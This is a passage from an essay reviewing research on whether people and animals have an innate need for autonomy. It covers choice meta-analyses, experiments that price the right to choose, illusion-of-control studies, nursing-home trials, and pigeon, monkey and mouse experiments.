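If people need autonomy, they should also become more interested in a task when they have some say in it. Zuckerman, Porac and colleagues (1978), in *On the Importance of Self-Determination for Intrinsically-Motivated Behavior*, tested this with pairs of people. One member of each pair picked three of six puzzles and decided how long to spend on each, and the other was given the same puzzles and times. The people who had made the choices spent more of their free time on puzzles afterwards. But they had also worked on puzzles they preferred, while their partners had not picked theirs, so the design doesn't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting puzzles one likes.

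Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, pooled 41 studies of the effects of choice. Choice raised intrinsic motivation by 0.30 or 0.36 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. It also improved effort and performance and made people feel more competent, but it had no clear effect on how much they learned afterwards.

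The true effect is probably smaller. Published studies found an effect about twice as large as unpublished ones did (0.41 versus 0.20), and the average fell by about a third when Patall and colleagues added estimates for studies that might be missing. Research on learning physical skills has a similar problem. The title of one meta-analysis states that "the combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs has substantially exaggerated" the benefits of letting learners control their own practice.

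Self-determination theorists had suggested that choices would help most when they reflected people's values, goals or interests. Patall and colleagues found the largest effect, 0.59, for choices that had nothing to do with what the task was meant to teach. For example, children playing a mathematics game in one experiment could choose the icon that represented them and name their opponents. Choosing between whole activities had an effect of only 0.16. The differences between types of choice were significant under only one of the two statistical models, but they don't support the prediction. Small choices may work well because they take little effort. Their effect is also good evidence that people enjoy choosing itself, since a child gains little from having one icon rather than another.

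The effect was also larger when researchers compared choice with the most controlling alternatives. In some studies, for example, people in the comparison group stated a preference and then didn't get it. Some of the apparent benefit of choice may therefore be the harm of refusing people what they had asked for, which is closer to reactance.

### Surveys of well-being

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from questionnaires. People who report more autonomy, competence and relatedness generally report better moods and less stress. Studies that follow the same people over time also find that they tend to feel worse on days, and even in hours, when they feel these needs are unmet. In a survey across 123 countries, each of the three needs was independently associated with well-being, and most of these associations remained after the researchers accounted for income, food, safety and other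 needs.

Whether autonomy causes well-being is less clear. Someone in a good mood may feel more willing to do the same chores. A kind manager may give employees more say and also make their days more pleasant in other ways. Comparing a person with herself on different days rules out differences in personality, but a good night's sleep could still improve both her mood and her sense of freedom. Trials that train teachers, parents or managers to support autonomy are better evidence of cause.

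Even if autonomy were proven to benefit people, that wouldn't show that the need for it was innate. Being able to read makes life better in most modern societies, and people who can't read may suffer for it, but nobody is born with a need to read. As the example of oxygen showed, a proven benefit also wouldn't mean that people have a drive to seek autonomy.

Necessary condition analysis, a newer method, tests whether anyone thrives without autonomy. An ordinary correlation can't show this, because autonomy and happiness can be correlated even when many people with little autonomy are happy. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025), in *Future directions for self-determination theory*, describe a study in which Olafsen and Marescaux applied the method to three samples of employees. Autonomy generally appeared to be necessary for well-being at work, though the results varied between workplaces. Relatedness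 did not consistently appear necessary. The method tests the claim that people need autonomy more strictly than a correlation does, but it still can't show where the need comes from.

### Whether people deprived of autonomy seek it

A drive should push people to act when they lack something. Sheldon and Gunz found that people short of autonomy want more of it. This is only partial evidence of a drive, because people want many things they never pursue.

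Radel, Pelletier and colleagues (2011), in *Restoration process of the need for autonomy*, looked for effects of autonomy deprivation that people might not notice in themselves. They used a lexical decision task, in which participants decide as fast as they can whether strings of letters are words. People tend to recognise a word faster when it relates to something already on their minds. After being deprived of autonomy, participants had ideas about autonomy more readily in mind and showed a bias towards approaching it.

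*Restoration processes after need thwarting* (Radel, Pelletier and Sarrazin, 2012) measured behaviour by recording how far participants turned away from a controlling function in a computerised puzzle. Those deprived of autonomy tried to regain it, but only if they felt competent. Wortman and Brehm similarly proposed, in their theory of reactance and helplessness, that people fight for control while they expect to succeed and give up when they don't.

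These results support the view that a lack of autonomy can motivate people. They don't show that the motivation is innate, because people who are short of money also think about it and look for ways to get it, even though the desire for money is learned. People may also avoid a controlling feature out of ordinary reactance to it rather than a general need for autonomy.

### Criticisms and replies

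The surveys' questions about needs can overlap with their questions about well-being. For example, self-determination theorists describe frustrated competence as a sense of failure and helplessness, which are also signs of depression, so a correlation between the two is not very informative. In some studies, however, unmet needs predicted suicidal thoughts in students even after researchers controlled for depressive symptoms. The need scales therefore probably measure something besides depression, though they may still partly measure it.

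The surveys also depend on what people say about themselves. Bradshaw and Ryan argue that a few questions can often assess autonomy effectively, but concede that such short measures miss part of what the theory means by autonomy. Howard and colleagues welcome studies that add measures of the body and brain. These measures don't always agree with the questionnaires. In one study of athletes, controlling coaches had more varied effects on heart-rate measures of stress than researchers had assumed. In another study, of frustrated competence, brain responses to feedback seemed to differ from what people reported.

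A more basic objection is that the theory is hard to refute. If people say they don't care about autonomy, the theorists can reply that people can need something without wanting it. If people crave power or security instead, the theorists can call this a substitute for unmet needs. When other psychologists found that making choices made people less persistent on later tasks, Moller, Deci and Ryan proposed that the experimenters had subtly pushed participants towards one option, so the choices weren't autonomous. They tested this explanation, however, and found that unpressured choices helped people persist.

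Ryan, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2018) reject the charge of vagueness, describing the theory as a set of formal propositions with clear predictions about how people's surroundings affect them. The theory's criteria for needs have also excluded a plausible candidate, doing good for others. Frank Martela and Ryan found that people feel better when they do good for others, but that feeling harmful to others did not predict distress once the researchers accounted for the three established needs. They concluded that doing good improves well-being but isn't a basic need.

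The established needs have not faced the same risk of removal. Howard and colleagues report that relatedness often failed the test of necessity at work, but they do not suggest dropping it, and a single test limited to workplaces would be a weak reason to do so. They want researchers to state the theory mathematically, partly because researchers would then have to define its terms more precisely. A model that specified how much autonomy a person could lose, and for how long, before well-being fell would be much easier to disprove.

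## Experiments that put a price on choice, and what separates choice from control

Self-determination theorists have good evidence that people often feel better when they have a say in what they do, but this doesn't show how much people would give up to have that say. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this by making people give up money or chances of a reward for the right to decide.

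Experiments that put a price on choice are hard to design because choosing usually gets people something better. A diner who pays extra to order from a menu instead of eating the set meal may just want the fish and not care about choosing. The intrinsic value of choice is whatever choosing is worth to her beyond the better meal. To measure it, an experimenter would have to find two dishes she likes equally and see whether she still pays for the menu.

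### Paying to choose between equal lotteries

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, did this with lotteries, whose value they could adjust in small steps. They analysed the decisions of 1,422 online participants.

Each person first made ten decisions between two lotteries. In every decision, lottery A offered a 75 per cent chance of 1,600 points and otherwise paid 600, an average of 1,350. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal probability. A computer program varied the larger prize between decisions to find the amount at which the person liked both lotteries equally. For someone who cares only about the average payout, this amount is 2,100 points, because the average of 600 and 2,100 is also 1,350. A more cautious person needs a larger prize to make up for the greater risk of lottery B.

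The person then learned that she would get one of these two equally attractive lotteries. She could pick it herself or let an anonymous participant pick it for her. She made ten more decisions, in which the terms for picking it herself ranged from a price of 600 points to a bonus of 600 points. One randomly drawn decision from each stage counted towards her pay, so she had a reason to answer honestly.

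Let U be the value of either lottery to her, p the price, and d the value she gets from choosing itself. She gets U + d − p if she picks the lottery and U if she lets the other participant pick. These are equal when p = d, so the highest price she will pay is the intrinsic value she places on the choice, which is zero if she cares only about her winnings.

In the experiment, 53.8 per cent of people would pay to choose, 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 27.1 per cent would pay not to choose. The average price was 67 points, or 5 per cent of lottery A's value. But the median was only 12 points, less than 1 per cent, so the average depends heavily on a minority who would pay a lot. Those who wanted to choose would pay 184 points on average, and those who did not would pay 119 to avoid it. These sums were tiny, since ten points were worth less than a penny. When Freundt and colleagues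 repeated the experiment in a laboratory for higher stakes, students would still pay 43 points on average, but the median was zero.

The method works only if people like the two lotteries equally, because otherwise they may pay to get the one they prefer. Of the 743 participants who picked a lottery themselves, 49.3 per cent picked A and 50.7 per cent picked B. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the split would be the same if half of them strongly preferred A and the other half B. Better evidence comes from the 49 per cent of participants whose first-stage decisions were the most consistent, so the program could match their lotteries precisely. They would pay 76 points on average, although picking the better lottery could gain them less than 1 per cent of its value. That gain is far too small to explain the average price, but it could explain the median price.

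The amount people would pay for a choice was also almost unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about autonomy and control, so it is evidently not a good measure of how autonomous they feel in the rest of their lives.

### Being ruled by a person or by a coin

In a later experiment with 195 people, Freundt and colleagues replaced the anonymous participant with a coin toss, and the average price fell from 67 points to 33. Roughly half of the price therefore seems to be for keeping another person from deciding, because people who valued only the act of picking should pay the same in both cases. This fits the essay experiment by Sensenig and Brehm, in which women resisted a partner who ordered them to argue the side they already favoured.

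Among the 97 most consistent people in the coin experiment, the average price was 15 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Perhaps people care even more about who decides for them than the main result suggests. But the coin toss may also have felt less like a loss of choice, because people who left the decision to a coin still chose exactly which odds they would face.

Another possibility is that people pay because they dislike leaving things to chance, and a stranger's decision is hard to predict. This could explain why they would pay 33 points to avoid the coin toss, but not why they would pay more to avoid the stranger, whose decision is no harder to predict than a coin toss.

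Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, reached a different conclusion. In experiments in France and Japan, they tried to separate three reasons for wanting to be in charge of a decision: independence from others, power and self-reliance. People in both countries valued being in charge, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. So it isn't settled whether people pay to avoid being ruled by someone else. They may pay when a stranger would make a simple choice for them, but not when they could do a task themselves.

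### Giving up better odds

Munuera and colleagues measured how much chance of a reward people would give up to make their own choice, using a task that other researchers had used with animals. In the first experiment, people preferred picking an image themselves (the free option) to taking the computer's image (the forced option) in 64 per cent of trials, although the best odds of a reward were the same for both options.

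Munuera and colleagues then improved the odds of the forced option for a new group of 36 people. In the free option, one image brought a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The computer's image brought a reward 75, 85 or 95 per cent of the time, and people took the free option in 68, 49 and 39 per cent of trials respectively. The researchers fitted a curve to these results and estimated that people would be indifferent when the forced option brought a reward 88 per cent of the time. Since 0.88 divided by 0.75 is about 1.17, people seem to want about 17 per cent more reward before they give up choosing.

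This estimate is rough. A straight line between the first two averages reaches 50 per cent when the forced option pays off about 84 per cent of the time, which would make the premium about 13 per cent. The participants also had little money at stake, as before.

The participants did not seem to be confused, since they estimated the odds fairly accurately and had learned them before they had to decide between the options. Curiosity does not explain the result well either, because the preference for choosing did not fade as the trials went on. Even when the forced option gave a reward 95 per cent of the time, 32 of the 36 participants sometimes took the free one.

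### Running a project

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied the right to run a project, which is closer to a job than the trivial decision of picking a lottery or an image. A participant called the principal had this right at the start. Whoever ran the project picked one of two versions, which usually favoured different people, and decided how much effort to put in and paid for it. An effort of 60, for example, gave the project a 60 per cent chance of success.

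The principal could hand the project over to another participant, the agent, on condition that he put in at least a minimum effort, which she set without knowing what he planned to do. Her best strategy was to set the minimum at the level of effort that would make her equally happy to run the project herself or leave it to him.

Suppose she would put in an effort of 60 herself, which costs her 36 points, and would hand the project over only if the other player put in at least 40. In one version of the game, running the project would give her a 60 per cent chance of 144 points and a 40 per cent chance of 64, an average of 112. Handing it over would give her, at worst, a 40 per cent chance of 140 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100, an average of 116. If she treats these gambles as equally good and cares only about averages, being in charge is worth 4 points to her.

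She might also have misjudged how hard to work. With an effort of 40, which would have cost her only 16 points, running the project would have brought in 116 points on average too. To make such mistakes less likely, Bartling and colleagues showed principals both gambles and let them change their decisions.

Later in the session, the principals stated how much each gamble was worth to them, without being told that the gambles came from their own decisions about the project. On average, the 69 principals valued the gambles from handing over the project 16.7 per cent more than the gambles from running it. To stay in charge, 83 per cent of them had given up something they themselves considered more valuable. The gap was only 7.1 per cent when the researchers compared the gambles' average payouts instead of the principals' valuations.

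When the experimenters doubled the payoffs, the value principals placed on being in charge also roughly doubled, which suggests that it would still matter in more important decisions. Principals valued being in charge less when their interests conflicted more with the agent's, whereas a desire for power over another person would more likely have had the opposite effect.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) repeated the experiment with 60 new principals and found an average premium of 17.0 per cent, almost exactly the original result. They also had 30 pairs make the principal's decisions together. The premium was 8.6 per cent for the 21 pairs who worked together smoothly and 38.7 per cent for the nine pairs with conflicts. There were too few pairs to say much about why.

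This figure matches the 17 per cent that Munuera and colleagues found only by coincidence, because theirs refers to the odds of a reward and this one to the value of a gamble. The smaller value that Freundt and colleagues found is not surprising, because someone who runs a project decides how hard to work and how much another person earns, as well as which option to pick.

### Whether the pleasure of choosing is learned

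All these experiments subtract what a person currently gains from choosing, but they don't rule out that past gains taught her to like choosing for its own sake.

Shoval, Karsh and Eitam (2022), in *Choosing to choose or not*, tried to separate this learned liking from the pleasure of choosing itself. Their participants opened 50 boxes of their own choice and 50 that a computer picked, and got the same points both ways. They then decided how to continue, and about 83 per cent preferred to choose for themselves. They did not think they had won more points by choosing, but they had enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it most were the most likely to want to keep choosing.

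The 83 per cent figure overstates how common the preference is, because people had to favour one or the other. In a version that let people say they did not mind, 17 of 44 did so, and 23, or 52 per cent, preferred to choose. This is close to the 53.8 per cent who would pay to choose between lotteries.

Shoval and colleagues reasoned that if the preference came from a lifetime of rewarded choices, another 50 choices would hardly change it. They therefore asked 254 other people to decide after only reading about the task, and 72 per cent preferred to choose. Making the choices seems to have increased the preference by about ten percentage points. In another experiment, people had to keep a number in mind while they opened the boxes. The preference fell to 66 per cent among those who chose freely and to 45 per cent among those who had to choose as randomly as possible.

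These results suggest that people enjoy acting on their preferences and enjoy it less when distracted. But most people preferred to choose even before they had tried the task, which is consistent with having learned to like choosing. The enjoyment itself could also be learned. A football fan's pleasure in a goal depends on years of following the team, but she would enjoy the match less if she had to memorise numbers while watching.

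### Options, influence and the belief in influence

People who say they want control may want options to choose from, influence over what happens, or the feeling that they have influence. They can have some of these without the others. The contestant in *Let's Make a Deal* had options but little influence. An office worker who adjusts a disconnected thermostat believes she is influencing the temperature but isn't. A committee member who doesn't realise that hers is the deciding vote has influence but doesn't feel that she does.

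The third experiment by Munuera and colleagues tested whether people still want options when these give them less influence. All the images now had the same odds of a reward, so people's picks didn't affect their chances of getting one. The computer also sometimes swapped the image they picked for the other one. Without swaps, people took the free option in 69 per cent of trials. When the computer swapped 15 or 30 per cent of their picks, this fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points respectively, which could easily be due to chance. However, the more often the computer swapped images, the less often people returned to the free option after taking the forced one.

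One explanation is that people want options because options make them feel luckier. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer published a study in which people either picked a lottery ticket or received one at random. As Monson, James and colleagues (2024) recount in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, people who had picked their ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it back, while the others wanted $1.96. Langer concluded that choosing had given people an illusion of control, a belief that they could influence an outcome that did not depend on what they did.

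Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, pointed out that people could ask for a higher price without this belief. Langer's tickets showed pictures or symbols, such as football players, so people may have picked a player they liked. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket they had picked if it then won.

Klusowski and colleagues ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test the idea more directly. In one of them, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. People who picked their number and people who received a random one both bet 21 cents on average. In another, people who picked one of four identical-looking chocolates did not expect to like it more than people who were assigned one, and did not like it more when they ate it.

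In the few cases where choosers seemed more confident, Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing was not the cause. Suppose some people believe that the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If they can choose, they will all take it and feel confident, but if the experimenter hands out tickets at random, only a third will get it. Choosers will be more confident on average, although choosing has not changed what anyone believes.

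In the last of the 17 experiments, people guessed which of three boxes contained a dollar and estimated the odds for each box. Monson and colleagues repeated it with 3,064 people, some of whom chose a box while the computer picked one for the others. About 22 per cent of each group gave unequal odds. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about superstitions, such as a belief in horoscopes, were more likely to do so.

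People may still overestimate their influence for other reasons, such as having practised or happening to win often. But it is now unlikely that they pay for choices mainly because choosing makes them feel luckier. Bartling and colleagues and Buffat and colleagues also measured illusion of control, and neither group found it related to how much participants valued being in charge.

A related claim about the illusion of control has also failed to replicate. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button and then judge how much their choice affected a green light. Students who were not depressed sometimes overestimated their influence, while depressed students judged it more accurately. Psychologists called this depressive realism, and some took it as a sign that healthy people need to overestimate their control. *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues,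 2022) repeated the experiment with 248 people online and 134 students and found no sign that depressed people were more accurate. In the online group, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more.

### Control in nursing homes

If people need control, giving more of it to people who have very little should improve their lives. Two well-known field experiments from the 1970s tested this in homes for the elderly, where staff make many of residents' daily decisions.

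Langer and Judith Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, studied 91 residents on two floors of a nursing home in Connecticut. On one floor, the administrator told the residents how much they could decide for themselves. They could choose a plant to look after and an evening to watch a film. On the other floor, he told the residents that it was the staff's job to look after them. These residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff decided which evening each resident would see the film. Three weeks later, the residents on the first floor reported being happier and more active, and the nurses thought that most of them had improved.

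Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died (15 per cent), compared with 13 of the 44 others (30 per cent). Rodin and Langer first reported this difference as clearly significant, then published a correction saying it was only marginally significant. If they had assigned residents individually, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9 times in 100. But they assigned whole floors, so a kinder nurse or a worse outbreak of flu on one floor could also have caused it. The study also can't show whether the residents benefited from having options, from having influence or from hearing that the administrator thought them capable.

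In *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged*, Richard Schulz (1976) tried to isolate the effect of control. University students visited residents of a retirement home for about two months. One group of residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. A second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come. A third got visits without warning, and a fourth had no visits. Each group had only ten residents.

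The residents who controlled the visits did better than those who had surprise visits or none. But those who only knew when to expect a visit did just as well, so both groups may have benefited from having something to look forward to. With ten people in each group, Schulz could have missed a modest additional benefit of control.

The visits ended with the study. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa (1978) checked on the residents two to three and a half years later, the health and spirits of the two groups that had benefited had declined, while those of the other two groups had stayed about the same. Schulz and Hanusa warned that giving people control and then taking it away may harm them. This fits Brehm's idea that people must believe they have a freedom before they can feel its loss. However, the residents who had only known when to expect visits declined too, so the decline may have come from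 losing the visitors rather than losing control.

### When people would rather not choose

A substantial minority of people avoid choosing even when choosing is free. Besides the 27 per cent who would pay to let someone else pick a lottery, Munuera and colleagues found that 16 of the 58 people in their first experiment seemed to focus on the worst possible outcome of choosing. Most of these 16 liked choosing when both images had the same odds, but liked it less as the odds moved apart and the consequences of a mistake grew worse, even though they rarely made one.

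Having too many options can also put people off choosing, but this effect is not reliable. For *When choice is demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in a grocery shop. Of the shoppers who stopped when it offered 6 jams, 30 per cent bought some, compared with 3 per cent when it offered 24. In *Can there ever be too many options?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies.

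Some choices are painful even when there are few options. In *Tragic choices* (2009), Botti, Orfali and Iyengar compared parents in the United States and France whose newborn babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. American parents usually had to make this decision, while in France doctors usually made it. The American parents tended to have more lasting negative feelings about it. In related experiments, people who imagined making such a decision felt worse than people who imagined a doctor making it, but were still reluctant to give the decision up.

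Such aversion doesn't refute an innate liking for choice, because other motives can override an innate drive. Seasick people refuse food, for example, even though hunger is innate. But a learned liking for choice would also vary from person to person, since some people's choices turn out badly.

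## Animals offered a choice or control

People might like having a choice because of stories, laws or praise for making up their own minds. Pigeons and rats have none of these, so if they also prefer to choose when choosing gains them nothing, their preference must have some other source.

### Two routes to the same food

To measure how much a pigeon values having a choice, experimenters let it pick between a route that leads to a choice and a route that doesn't. Psychologists call this two-stage procedure a concurrent chain.

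Catania (1975), in *Freedom and knowledge*, put pigeons in a chamber with six keys, small discs for pecking. Pecking a white key on the lower left could light two more keys, one blue and one amber. Pecking a white key on the lower right could light only one, which was green or red. Each white key worked only after an unpredictable wait that averaged 30 seconds, so it made sense for a pigeon to try both.

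Suppose a pigeon pecks two white keys in the order left, right, left, and the last peck opens the left-hand route. The pigeon can now peck either a blue key or an amber one, and a peck on either after 20 seconds brings food. The right-hand route would have offered only a green key, with the same food after the same wait. The experimenter measures the pigeon's preference by the share of its earlier pecks that went to each white key. A pigeon that cares only about food should peck the two white keys about equally. A pigeon might also peck the left key more because it likes that side, so experimenters swap the routes and see whether the bird switches to the key that now leads to the choice.

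Catania's pigeons preferred the route with two keys. In 1970, Voss and Homzie had similarly reported that rats in a maze took a path that offered a choice of routes over a direct path to the same outcome. They concluded that choice has intrinsic value, but Munuera and colleagues, who used a similar two-stage design with people, consider that conclusion debatable. A branching path also gives a rat more to explore, which could also explain the preference.

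Goldsmith (2013), in *Choosing to Choose*, repeated Catania's experiment, using six hens, and also found a preference for two keys. But a hen that pecks the left key slightly more often may also open the left-hand route more often and eat more of her meals there, which could turn a slight preference into a strong one. Goldsmith therefore changed the first stage so that the hens entered both routes equally often. The preference was then weaker. She had expected a shorter first stage to strengthen it, but shortening the stage did not bring the preference back to its original level.

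### Other reasons to prefer two keys

Besides offering a choice, two lit keys are brighter and more varied than one, and they may carry more information. Catania found that information matters to pigeons. When only one key in a pair would bring food, they preferred pairs whose different colours indicated which one over pairs in which both keys were the same colour.

In *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons*, Catania and Sagvolden removed these differences by lighting four keys on both routes. Green keys brought food and red keys brought nothing. One route had three green keys and one red, so the pigeon could choose among three keys that brought food. The other had one green key and three red. Both routes therefore had the same number of keys, the same two colours and one odd key out. They also provided the same amount of information, because with a three-to-one split the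 colour of a random key gives 0.81 bits on average, whichever colour is more common.

Despite all this, the four pigeons tested still preferred to have a choice. The two routes still differed in one way, because a pigeon that pecked carelessly would hit a green key three times in four on one route and once in four on the other. But the strength of the birds' preference did not depend on how well the colours guided their pecking. If the pigeons had only wanted to avoid mistakes, the birds that made the most mistakes should have had the strongest preference.

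Pigeons might also prefer two keys to one because two keys give them a larger area to peck. Cerutti and Catania tested this explanation in 1997 by varying the size of the keys. Pigeons typically preferred a standard key to a small one but were indifferent between a standard key and a large one, so extra area can't easily explain why they prefer two standard keys to one. However, most pigeons preferred one standard key to two small ones with the same total area, so they seem to care more about a comfortable target than about having a choice.

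Recent experience may also matter more than choice. In *Effects of experience on preference between forced and free choice*, Ono (2004) gave pigeons experience of particular combinations of routes before testing them. The birds then tended to favour what they had not had recently, whether or not it offered a choice. A liking for novelty could produce this result, and so could boredom, which Goldsmith discusses as habituation. In one experiment she cites, rats pressed a lever for several kinds of pellet and a grape-flavoured drink, and they slowed down less when the rewards were more varied.

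A liking for one location may also explain some preferences, as in the most recent test, *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference*. Only three of its eleven pigeons clearly preferred to choose. Every final option was rewarded half the time, so the birds could not get more rewards by taking the route with a choice. This result is hard to reconcile with the consistent preferences found in 1980, but the four birds in that study are too few to show how common a preference is among pigeons.

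An extra option also gives an animal a backup. Fruit trees can be bare and water holes can dry up, so an animal with two sources is safer than an animal with one, even if neither has failed yet. Giving the same reward on both routes does not remove this motive for keeping a second option, because the animal can't know that the rewards will stay the same.

*Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes an experiment by Perdue and Brown in which capuchin monkeys chose between two on-screen icons that differed in risk but brought the same amount of food overall. Each time a monkey picked one icon, the other shrank, and it would eventually vanish unless the monkey picked it. The capuchins periodically picked the icon they liked less, which kept it from vanishing. Englund and Cronin take this as evidence that having choices is valuable in itself, but wanting a backup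 source of food would explain the behavior just as well.

### Monkeys that ordered their own tasks

In *Perceived Control in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Washburn, Hopkins and Rumbaugh (1991) let rhesus monkeys choose from a menu of simple computer games, which they played with a joystick. The monkeys did better at games they had chosen than at the same games when the computer assigned them. This may show that control is motivating, or only that monkeys concentrate better on a game they feel like playing.

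Perdue and colleagues (2014) tried to separate the two. Six capuchins and five rhesus monkeys had to play the same four games in every round, for the same food. At the start of each round, the monkey moved a cursor to one of two icons. One icon let the monkey choose the order of the games, and the other let the computer set it.

At first the computer copied the order the monkey had most recently chosen. The capuchins chose for themselves in 53.5 per cent of rounds and the rhesus monkeys in 51.9 per cent, and no individual had a significant preference. Perdue and colleagues then had the computer use a random order. After about 500 rounds with the same icons, roughly half of the monkeys preferred to choose, and those monkeys chose for themselves about two thirds of the time. The researchers replaced the icons twice more, and by the third pair all 11 monkeys preferred to choose.

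But monkeys that chose the order may also have got their food sooner, by starting with the quickest games. Copying the monkey's own order removes this advantage, so the researchers went back to copying, now that the monkeys had much more experience. By the third pair of icons, four of the five rhesus monkeys preferred to choose. Of the five capuchins that completed this stage, only two ever did, each with just one pair. No monkey ever preferred the copied order.

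Only some of the monkeys, mainly the rhesus monkeys, still preferred to choose when the computer copied their order, although Englund and Cronin write that the monkeys in general did. These few animals are still some of the best evidence that a nonhuman may like choosing for its own sake. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the monkeys had just spent some 1,500 rounds in which the menu of games led to a better order than the computer's, and they may have learned to like the menu itself. The two options also looked different, despite the careful design, because the menu showed four pictures at first while the computer's order showed one at a time.

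### Pigeons that chose not to choose

Animals do not always take the route with more options. Goldsmith describes an experiment by Hayes and colleagues (1981) in which pigeons chose between two routes. One led to a red key and a green key, and the other led only to the green key. The green key gave four seconds of access to food after a delay. The red key gave food immediately but for a shorter time, which the experimenters varied from two seconds down to a quarter of a second.

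When red gave the birds relatively long access to food, they strongly preferred the route with both keys and always pecked red once there. This is weak evidence that they valued choice, since they may just have wanted the faster food. As red gave less access to food, they began to peck green when they had both keys and to prefer the route that offered only green.

This later preference is more informative because the route with both keys offered everything the other one did, plus an option the pigeons could have ignored. They may have avoided it to keep away from temptation, as people on a diet don't keep biscuits in the house. A pigeon that gave in to the red key would get a quarter of a second of food instead of four seconds. Hayes and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. The birds were not just favouring one side, since they followed the green-only route when it moved to the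 other side, and the mere presence of a second key did not put them off.

The pigeons resemble the people in the experiments by Munuera and colleagues who liked choosing less as the consequences of mistakes became worse. Pigeons may enjoy choosing, but not enough here to make up for the risk of choosing badly.

Monkeys may value having options more. In 1999 Suzuki gave long-tailed macaques a similar chance to avoid choosing by taking a route that led only to the better alternative. They did not prefer this route, and they took the one with a choice more often as it included more of the better alternatives. According to Goldsmith, Suzuki found in 1997 that people's preference for choosing also grew with the number of options, provided these were at least as rewarding as the single option. If the options were less rewarding, people had no preference between the routes.

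### Mice at the controls

In all these experiments, the animal chooses between routes laid out for it, and nobody interferes with its choice. Kavanau's studies, beginning with *Compulsory regime and control of environment in animal behaviour I. Wheel-running* (1963), are closer to the human experience of being overruled. His captive mice could press levers to control conditions in their enclosures, including a motor-driven running wheel. They tended to reverse settings that he imposed. For example, if he started the wheel, they would stop it, although they ran in it willingly when they had started it themselves.

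The mice may have been defying the experimenter because they disliked having a setting imposed on them, but mice that simply enjoyed pressing levers would have behaved the same way. The switch had only two positions, so any press reversed the setting the experimenter had just chosen.

Rodents seem to enjoy making things happen. In *An Analysis of Response-Contingent Light Change Reinforcement*, Russell (1971) studied rats that pressed a bar when the only result was a brief change in the light. He varied their earlier experience of light changes to test whether they pressed out of a need for stimulation or curiosity about new things. The results supported neither explanation, and he concluded that the rats found controlling the change rewarding.

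The mice may also have wanted a different setting at that moment. In *Lengthened circadian rhythms in mice with self-controlled ambient light intensity* (2024), mice quickly learned to set the brightness of their room by poking their noses into a device. The brightness they set rose and fell in a cycle of about 24.5 hours, slightly ahead of their own activity. If mice want different light at different times, any fixed setting will not suit them for part of the day, and a mouse that changes it may just be making itself comfortable.

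A sudden change can also frighten an animal, especially one inside a wheel that starts to turn. To test whether mice object to being controlled, an experimenter could make the changes gradual, match them to what each mouse usually picks at that hour, and compare how soon the mouse reverses them with how soon it reverses its own settings. A mouse that is only playing with the lever should reverse both equally soon.

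### Working for food that is free

Some animals work for food when they could get the same food without working, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Gerbils, for example, preferred to eat from a bowl of 200 sunflower seeds mixed with sand rather than a bowl of 1,000 seeds without sand. Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün, in *Pigeons Consistently Prefer Easy Over Harder Access to Food*, report that researchers have seen this in many species, most clearly when the animals are not very hungry, the work is moderate and food is not too scarce.

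Anselme and colleagues gave 16 pigeons a choice between a bowl of uncovered grain and a bowl of grain covered with sawdust. The pigeons strongly preferred the uncovered grain, whether the bowls held plenty of food or little. A drug that makes rats more willing to work for food in such tests did not change the pigeons' preference. But the birds had gone without food for 24 hours before each series of sessions, and hungry animals are less likely to work for food they could have for free.

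Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973) found in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food* that most rats, but not all, preferred free food to food they had to press a lever for. Habit can also make animals do extra work for a while. In a maze experiment, rats that had received unequal training on a long and a short path took the short path on only 20 per cent of their first 15 test runs, but then came to prefer it.

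Contrafreeloading is weak evidence of a drive for autonomy. A gerbil can eat from either bowl whenever it likes, so digging for food in the sand gives it no extra freedom. It may dig because it enjoys digging, or because digging helps it find out how much food the sand contains, which would be useful if the other bowl ran out.

### Open doors in captivity

Animals in zoos and laboratories have little control over their lives, so giving them some should help them if they need it. Englund and Cronin report that monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had levels of the stress hormone cortisol similar to those of monkeys that never heard the noise, while monkeys without a lever had raised levels. Marmosets showed more signs of good welfare when they had extra light or heat, and still more when they controlled it themselves. Experiments comparing shocks that animals can and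 can't escape are a stronger test of control, and have also shown which parts of the brain are involved.

Access to more space also seems to help. Gorillas and chimpanzees showed more signs of positive feelings when they could choose between indoor and outdoor areas. Polar bears played together more, and spent less time on repetitive movements such as pacing, when they could enter private dens. Yet opening the dens increased the time the bears used them by only 2 per cent, so Englund and Cronin infer that the bears benefited from having the choice rather than from the dens themselves.

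However, an animal can highly value something it rarely uses. Englund and Cronin themselves describe mink that spent four times as long in nest boxes as in swimming baths, but worked much harder to reach the baths. Only the loss of the baths raised their cortisol. A den that a polar bear rarely enters could still matter to it as a refuge from other bears or visitors.

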